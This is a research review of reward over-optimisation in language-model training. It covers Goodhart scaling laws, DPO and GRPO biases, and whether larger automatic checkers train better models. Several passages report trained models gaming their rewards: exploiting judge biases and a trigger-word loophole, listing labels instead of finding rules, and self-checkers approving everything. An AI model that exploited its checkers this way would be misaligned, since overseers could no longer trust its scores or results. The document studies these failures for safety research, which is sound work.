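A more capable model might find a reward model's mistakes faster. Gao and colleagues tested this only briefly, with language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly identical gaps between proxy and gold scores. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger models gain less from a fixed reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation of a weak checker grew at similar rates in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

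A newer experiment points the other way. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using language models as judges to choose between drafts. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. When the training judge had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before its verdict, the size of the writer made a large difference:

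| Size of the trained model | Training step with the highest gold rating |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end, at about 460 |
| 4 billion | About 320 |
| 8 billion | About 130 |

The 8-billion-parameter writer also reached the highest peak, so the extra size was harmful only if training went on too long. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, larger writers did better. The two results may not conflict, because Raychev and colleagues measured progress in training steps, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, and the training methods also differed.

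Larger judges helped overall, even when they were bigger than the model they were training. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how good a writer it would train. In one comparison, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced better stories than training with a later version of it that was 82.3% accurate. A developer whose reward model becomes more accurate on a test as it gets larger still has to check what happens during training.

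DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4's judgements of summaries in place of the gold score. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the KL constraint was loose, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

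The problem is partly that a set of comparisons leaves much of the model's behaviour unspecified. Suppose there are three possible answers, and two raters disagree about the first two while nobody rates the third. DPO's loss is lowest when the model treats the first two answers equally. A model that splits its probability between them achieves this, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on the unrated answer.

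The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately and relied more heavily on answer length, while the largest model was less prone to over-optimising and showed little or no decline with IPO. But in DPO the language model also acts as its own reward model, so enlarging it improves both at once. This result therefore doesn't show that a larger model would be safer to train against a fixed, separate reward model.

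Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. So the data support a rise and fall but don't identify the exact formula.

### How much does more feedback buy?

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

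They derive this from a simple selection problem. Imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes some of them suitable, and p is the chance that any given answer is suitable. The developer sees M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and must then pick a suitable answer. The gain over picking blindly can't exceed:

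gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Two separate limits produce this bound.

The first limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The comparisons can at most identify the best of those 2pM answers. The expected maximum of draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly with the number of draws, from about 2.5 standard deviations above average with 100 draws to 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000. It never exceeds the square root of twice the logarithm of the number of draws.

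The KL divergence sets the second limit. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2, so a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. This also explains why Gao and colleagues' curves rise with the square root of KL before the proxy's errors outweigh the gains.

A developer can get reasonably close to the bound by comparing every pair in a group of answers. Comparing all pairs among m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so M comparisons can fully rank about √(2M) answers. The logarithm of √(2M) is about half that of M when M is large, so with full overlap between prompts and large budgets, this strategy achieves about 71% of the bound. Random labelling mistakes don't change the form of the law, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the mistakes average out.

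To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They then found the highest gold reward each proxy could deliver on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, first using best-of-n and then reweighting the answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. They did not train a language model against the proxies.

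With the smallest proxy, clean labels and best-of-n, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, √(log M) explained 97.2%. When the team added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96%.

This is strong evidence that the returns to feedback diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the first test and did slightly better than √(log M) with the smallest proxy and noisy labels, while √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies with clean labels. The choice of formula has only a modest effect on a short forecast. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add about 37% of the improvement seen across the whole experiment under log M and about 30% under √(log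 M).

However, none of the four formulas the team compared has a ceiling, so the experiment can't show whether the gains eventually stop. In the theory, the gains never stop, because a normal distribution has no maximum. But honesty does have a maximum, since an answer can't contain fewer than zero false claims.

To illustrate the bound, suppose that every comparison is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter. A rough price for labels is $300 per 1,000, which is about what crowd workers' labels cost in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback.

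| Comparisons | Rough cost | Upper bound on the gain (standard deviations) | KL divergence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $900 | 4.17 | 8.7 |
| 30,000 | $9,000 | 4.69 | 11.0 |
| 300,000 | $90,000 | 5.16 | 13.3 |
| 3 million | $900,000 | 5.59 | 15.6 |
| 30 million | $9 million | 5.98 | 17.9 |

Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the bound by 0.43 standard deviations, or about 8%. Raising it a full standard deviation above its starting value of 5.16 would take about 86 million comparisons. These are limits under ideal conditions, not forecasts. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers, the largest selection in the experiments, gives a KL divergence of only about 8, which limits the gain to about 4 standard deviations however much feedback there is.

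So a developer can't expect to make behaviour much safer by buying more of the same comparisons. Choosing them better may cost less. The team assumes that the developer picks all the pairs in advance, but collecting ratings where the current reward model is uncertain could be more efficient. In the formula, p and M appear only as a product, so a reward model that applied what it learned to ten times as many prompts would help as much as ten times the data. Larger reward models may improve in this way, but the formula has no term for model size and the team did not test this.

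The law can also help developers decide when to stop optimising. Each tenfold increase in comparisons supports only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and going further risks over-optimisation. But nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers still need to monitor quality during training with judgements the reward model wasn't trained on.

Even a real gain in average reward may do little for safety. An assistant could raise its average by becoming much more helpful on ordinary prompts, while giving dangerous instructions as often as before.

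### What if the errors are extreme?

A limit on KL divergence protects the developer only if very large errors in the reward are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. It can do this by very rarely producing an answer whose reward is far too high. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty can keep improving the model.

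Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores were broadly consistent with light tails. That is reassuring about those models, but their errors are probably not independent of quality, and future rewards could behave differently.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar selection problem. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal defined by outcomes does worse than one acting at random. Avoiding this requires either an impractical amount of information about what people want or a limit on the agent's capability. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and passed tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any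 change accepted, while a very capable one could find an extreme way to score well.

The two theories differ in what they assume about untested options. In Aouad and colleagues' model, an answer that nobody compared is on average as good as any other, so choosing it by mistake does no worse than the starting model. Marklund and colleagues assume that most of the outcomes a powerful agent might seek out are far worse than leaving the world alone. The first assumption seems reasonable for short written answers. The second is harder to dismiss for agents that control real systems, and experiments with best-of-n selection can't test it.

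### The gold reward is also a model

The main limitation of the three scaling studies is that none measured true quality. As a substitute, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, and Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They did so because of cost, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all earlier work relied on similar substitutes.

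The riddle is a small example of the problem. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so by the experiment's own standard, picking from 30,000 answers produced a better result than picking from ten, though most people would disagree.

*AlpacaFarm* gives direct evidence that a model used as the gold standard can hide over-optimisation. It compared training on human preferences with training on GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. Quality rose and then fell with human feedback, but didn't fall with feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt. With 13 different simulated raters and a quarter of the labels reversed at random, the decline returned, which suggests that the consistency of GPT-4's choices had concealed it.

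Raychev and colleagues found another warning sign in one of their best-rated runs, where 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. They also asked a different, larger model to recheck 80 comparisons between stories from the two kinds of judge. In 42 of them, barely more than half, it chose the kind that the gold judge had favoured.

None of these experiments can detect errors that human raters share, because a gold model trained on those raters' choices would reward the same errors. The measured gap between proxy and gold could shrink while the assistant became more flattering. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work. Their falling β shows that a larger reward model matches the gold model more reliably under optimisation, but not whether the gold model was right.

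## Do biases in the training algorithm persist as compute grows?

Reinforcement learning can teach the wrong behaviour even when every reward is correct, because the algorithm also determines how strongly each reward changes the model. Some widely used formulas weaken the penalty on long wrong answers, or give extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. More compute doesn't remove these biases, but developers often can by changing one term in the formula. The harm depends on the task. In mathematics, the bias barely changes the final success rate, but in one prediction experiment it made a model badly overconfident.

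### Why long wrong answers get a weaker penalty

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer and applies the result to each token. A positive result makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

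Suppose a model answers a question four times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are right, the average and the spread of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
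| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

The two wrong answers receive the same total penalty, but at the point where they diverge, the token that leads to the short one gets −0.01 and the token that leads to the long one gets only −0.001. Training therefore discourages the long answer less, and wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

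*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this length bias. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion but object that the original explanation is too simple, because a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum that GRPO divides. In their account, when the advantage is negative, the model can reduce its loss by making the token that ends the answer less likely, so it tends to keep writing.

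Fatemi and colleagues make a related argument about proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for RLHF. PPO usually gives less credit or blame to tokens further from the end of the answer, with the amount falling by about 5% per token. The total for a long answer is therefore about 20 times the final reward, whatever the length. If the program then divides this total by the number of tokens, a reward of −0.5 becomes a penalty of 0.01 per token for a 1,000-token answer, but 0.001 for a 10,000-token answer.

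To test whether the loss makes answers longer, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer. They treat this as direct evidence that the loss drove the growth, but the loss formula divides by answer length, so the loss would also fall if answers grew for any other reason.

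In PPO, the bias comes from the code and not the published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations, and all of them divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's objective has no such division. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every text sequence has the same length and the division does no harm. Ball's claim that these biases are mathematical properties of the objectives and not implementation bugs is true of GRPO but not of PPO, which without the division would give long and short wrong answers about the same total penalty.

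### Why very easy and very hard questions count for more

GRPO's other division, by the standard deviation of rewards, creates a difficulty bias. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Dividing by it therefore enlarges updates most on questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

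| Chance of a right answer | Spread | Weight compared with a 50% question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 5.0 |

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with large groups, this weighting makes GRPO maximise the average of arcsin(√p) across questions rather than the average of p. By that measure, raising a question's success rate from 0% to 10% is worth about three times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective to maximising the average of p.

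Training methods other than GRPO can also weight questions by difficulty. Davis and Recht show that a common form of fine-tuning, which samples several answers and trains on the right ones, roughly maximises the logarithm of p. A question the model gets right 1% of the time then has 50 times the weight of one it gets right half the time. CAPE's training data have an implicit weighting too, although Davis and Recht's result doesn't apply exactly because CAPE also trains on repaired answers. Ball argues that CAPE has no difficulty weighting because it simply fine-tunes the model on answers that pass, but that selection is what introduces the weighting.

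### What Dr. GRPO fixed

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It drops the division by the spread and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and, separately, with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer under both as rewards rose. Once rewards were rising more slowly, only GRPO's answers kept getting longer. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's, but its wrong answers were substantially shorter, which saved tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern.

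Later studies mostly agree. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a fine-tuning method trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, as the explanation predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated one of its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same trends in performance. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging gave longer answers when it was wrong, but this is weaker evidence because wrong answers are often longer anyway. Fatemi and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens for right answers and 1,107 for wrong ones, and they saw the same tendency in models without reinforcement learning.

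Removing the division by length from a training formula removes the bias it causes, so Ball's description of such biases as patched but not solved is too harsh for a particular bias. It is fairer as a description of the field. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls Dr. GRPO and a similar correction partial and heuristic. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a newer algorithm, GSPO, changed other parts of GRPO but kept the length bias, which then affected training more strongly.

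Researchers are also still finding new biases, and at least one of them shrinks with compute. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that small groups make GRPO underestimate the advantage of answers to hard questions and overestimate it for easy ones. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time and answers each question eight times. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. In any group with a right answer, the measured success rate is at least 12.5%, so before scaling, that answer's advantage is at most 0.875 when it should be 0.99. With 64 answers, it could be as high as 0.984. A developer can therefore reduce this error by using more compute to sample larger groups.

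### When does a bias change the final model?

A bias in the formula may affect the course of training but not its result. Davis and Recht point out that if a model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, and training continues until it does, then p, arcsin(√p) and log p all lead to the same result. The length bias should also fade as fewer wrong answers remain to be lengthened. On tasks with clear right answers, larger models should come closer to answering every question correctly, so these biases may do less harm as models grow, even though the formula stays the same.

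This reasoning fails when no answer is reliably right. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the outcome that occurred, which should encourage calibrated predictions, but GRPO still made the models overconfident.

To see why, suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and the model gives two predictions, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% prediction scores slightly higher than the 70% prediction. If it doesn't, the 90% prediction scores much lower.

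| Outcome | Advantage of the 90% prediction, without dividing by the spread | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (80% of the time) | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (20%) | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.01 | +0.60 |

Without the division, the two predictions score almost equally, as they should, because they miss the true probability by the same amount. The division makes the rare, large penalty the same size as the frequent, small reward, so training strongly favors the more confident prediction. It also favors 99% over 90% for the same reason, so it keeps pushing the model towards certainty.

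In a simulation with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO drove predictions to the most extreme values available. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on data from real experiments that tested whether disabling a gene strongly affected cells.

| Algorithm | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 0.036 | 68% |
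| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the event happened. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Longer training would not help, because the bias gets stronger as the model becomes more confident. Deleting one term removed nearly all the excess error without a larger model or more data.

*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training agents to forecast events, shows that with several possible outcomes the division can make predictions too cautious as well as overconfident, or move probability from one outcome to another. The agents' developers left the division out.

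### Final level and speed

The largest public study of how such choices affect training is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Most of its experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the team measured the model's pass rate, the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

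pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the final level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is, so these two describe the speed of learning.

| Training setup | Final level (A) | Processor-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 |
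| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

How quickly a training setup improves can be a poor guide to its final performance. According to the fitted curves, the standard recipe makes about 90% of its total gain in the first 8,000 hours, while the version with longer answers makes only 34%. Someone comparing setups after short runs could easily pick the one that ends lower.

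Some changes to the algorithm also changed the final level. Two newer formulas for limiting the size of each update did considerably better than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Within DAPO, changing the limit raised or lowered the final level. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the final level from 0.52 to 0.61, because the program that generated the answers and the program that trained on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. None of these errors came from the reward, and extra compute alone would not have removed them.

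According to the study, the method of averaging over tokens, the scaling of advantages and the choice of which problems to repeat mostly affect how fast performance improves. But some of these choices also changed the final performance. For example, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised it, and one way of averaging ended slightly higher than the others.

The team also combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 hours for each run. All the final levels were within 0.02 of each other, which is about the variation between repeated runs. Even reversing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped the larger one. The effect of a choice on the final level therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

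One of these reversals restored GRPO's averaging within each answer, which causes the length bias, and another restored its division by the spread, which causes the difficulty bias. Neither noticeably lowered the final level, which fits Davis and Recht's argument. However, the study measured only whether answers were correct, so it would have missed overconfidence. It also interrupted the model's reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens, which limited the effect of any length bias. The damage could be greater when length is poorly controlled. Training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers reached the length limit, and a standard GRPO run broke down this way after about 6,000 hours. A length bias could contribute to such failures, but the team did not test that.

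### How far do the predictions reach?

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of its longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The estimated final level was 0.645 when the curve was fitted to the first half and 0.655 when it was fitted to the whole run. A power law fitted to the same first half predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. For a much larger model, an S-curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also predicted the results well up to 45,000.

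These forecasts are impressive by the standards of post-training research, but they cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute, on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. In 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* attempted a harder forecast. It fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model and used them to predict performance up to step 350, including on other subjects. The predictions were good in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning. When the model trained only on mathematics, its scores were closer to a line with no ceiling than to an S-curve. When some coding problems were added, the scores levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Whether scores approach a ceiling within reach can therefore depend on the training data.

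Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted performance in two video games at up to 100 times more compute (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*). But they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment, because the best model size in one game sometimes shrank as compute grew.

### What about safety behaviour?

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Bereket and Leskovec's experiment is closer to a test of honesty, since a model that says 99% when it should say 80% misleads its user, but its subject was biology. If a developer used GRPO to discourage dangerous instructions, the formula would penalize each token in a 1,000-token set of instructions a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token set. These studies don't test whether this difference makes a model less safe.

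There is a direct test for DPO, which has a different weakness. Its loss can improve while both answers in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a polite refusal 45% of the time, a blunt refusal 45% of the time, and help 10% of the time. If raters prefer the polite refusal, the loss would improve if those rates changed to 30%, 5% and 65%, because the polite refusal would be six times as likely as the blunt one. But the model's total refusal rate would have fallen from 90% to 35%.

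*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports this effect in two models trained with DPO solely to refuse harmful requests. In more than 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The refusal rate fell more in the larger model, but the two models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show that the problem grows with model size.

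## Do automatic checkers improve with scale, and does the trained model benefit?

Larger models are usually better at spotting definite mistakes, and a better checker usually trains a better model. Both gains shrink or disappear when the checker's rules leave out part of what the developer wanted. To show that safety training improves with the size of its checker, researchers need evidence that larger models check more accurately, that more accurate checking trains a better model, and that the trained model behaves better in cases the checker didn't cover. Ball's comparison of checker sizes couldn't separate these effects because learned checkers supplied both the training signal and the rubric scores.

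### Are larger models better checkers?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used people's votes to decide which answer in each pair was better.

Some tests paired a good answer with one that contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a drift off the topic. On these, the loss fell as a power law with more training data at all three model sizes. Six tests had known right answers, in areas such as code, mathematics and general knowledge. With more data, the largest model improved on all six, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest improved on none. On questions of taste, more data didn't reduce the loss at any size.

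The tests may explain part of that last result. Larger reward models relied less on length and formatting, but some of the people and models that labelled the tests still favoured long answers. After Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the largest model beat the middle-sized one on most of the tests of taste, though more data still didn't help.

Larger checkers were better at rejecting flawed answers, but they weren't clearly better at judging safety. The team also fine-tuned the two larger models on three smaller preference datasets, with and without the Stack Exchange training. The 72-billion-parameter model was better at rejecting off-topic and mistaken answers in all six comparisons. But it was worse in all six at choosing the more harmless answer, scoring 69.4% in one of them against the smaller model's 72.7%. Its results on other safety tests were mixed. Two sizes can't establish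 a trend, but these results suggest that a checker can get better at finding errors without getting better at recognising harm.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured checking by how much it improves a set of answers. A model writes 128 answers to a question, a checker scores them, and the researchers keep the ones that score well. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers they keep minus the accuracy of all the answers. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement:

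relative gap = (accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of all answers) / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

If 60% of all answers are right and 72% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 12 points and the relative gap is 30%.

When models checked their own mathematics and reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. On trivia questions, accuracy rose from 14% with 1.5 billion parameters to 41% with 72 billion, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. This makes sense if a model that doesn't know a fact also can't recognise it. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited from checking. One of them solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it kept after checking were right.

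Newer models show a similar pattern. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the gap between producing facts and checking them tended to be wider in the smaller models of the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families. It also measured a bias towards affirming statements, which makes a checker let errors through. In GPT 5.4 the bias was about the same at every size. In Gemini 3 the smaller models had it but the largest did not.

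Large checkers can also be easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers*. One of these, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave model judges answers with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. On average, Llama-3-70B approved these answers 81% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 67%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1.

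### Does a better checker train a better model?

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. One model turned each prompt into a checklist, another checked each item, and the reward was the share of items satisfied. A fixed program then scored the trained model on IFEval, a test with the same 25 kinds of instruction. The program was not used in training, so answers that merely fooled the checker would not raise the score.

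The untrained model scored 73.9%. The table shows the scores after 200 steps of training with two sizes of checker from the same family:

| Who wrote the checklist | 20-billion-parameter checker | 120-billion-parameter checker |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, a stronger model | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Nobody (the true requirements) | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training with the larger checker produced a better model in every row. The gain over the smaller checker was 5.9 points with the worst checklist but only 0.7 with the true requirements. When the untrained model was the checker and used R1's checklist, training brought no improvement.

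Training directly on the program's verdicts gave 87.2%, 3.2 points more than R1's checklist with the larger checker. Supplying the true requirements closed 2.6 of those points, so about four fifths of the gap came from the checklist and the rest from the checker. A stronger model could write better checklists here because the prompts stated the requirements, but even a very capable model has to guess requirements that nobody has stated.

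As with Raychev and colleagues' story judges, a checker's accuracy on a fixed sample was a poor guide to its value in training. On the untrained model's answers, the smaller checker accepted 87% of satisfied items and rejected 72% of failed ones. The larger checker's figures were 86% and 71%, yet it trained the better model. Conversely, Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, attributes this to training itself, which pushes a model towards outputs that the checker misjudges, as in over-optimisation.

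*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this happening during training. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and changed only the checker. On medical answers, the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of criteria, and the strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. Every 25 steps, the team counted the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

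With the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The strong checker made about one seventh as many of these errors, but of the same kinds, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

A separate medical test, HealthBench, gave the same ranking. The model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one run, and the two checkers differed in more than size.

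*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) varied the checker more widely while always training the same half-billion-parameter model. With checkers of up to 4 billion parameters, the trained model's win rate generally rose with checker size, though not with every increase. Even a checker with random weights produced a model that beat the untrained one 55.8% of the time, so beating the untrained model isn't enough to show that a checker works.

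Other studies enlarged the trained model and the checker together. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models learned from comparisons between their own answers. Their win rate against their untrained versions was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also found larger gains in larger models, with mixed results in the smallest. These results are encouraging for the method as a whole, but they can't show how much of the gain came from better checking.

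A model that checks itself can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient checker. When Dash and colleagues trained a model on its own checks without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They attribute the drop to the model approving almost everything. With labelled examples and a penalty for lenient approvals, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

### Which checking errors do the most harm?

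Gupta and Joshi conclude that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the trained model can learn to trigger the errors. If the errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor J:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.8, so a model trained with it should still improve, but more slowly. In one experiment, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, though another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

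Checker errors are far more dangerous when the model can trigger them. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The model learned to exploit this loophole during training, and its share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi added eight known biases to a model judge. The model being trained learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. A larger checker that halves the average error rate may therefore bring little benefit if the remaining errors are easy to exploit repeatedly.

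### What does an incomplete rule miss?

Even a checker that applies its rubric perfectly can reward bad answers if the rubric omits something. In the medical experiment with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

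The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Listing every way a medical answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

The stronger checker reduced this problem but didn't solve it. On a seven-point scale, overall quality fell by 2.3 points with the weak checker and by about 1 point with the strong one. The judges that worked without the rubric were also models, so people might have preferred different answers.

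Tests of code have the same weakness, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers increased the number of tests in a popular coding benchmark 80-fold, measured success fell by as much as 29%. In a set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule should produce. Trained models learned to list the labels instead, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

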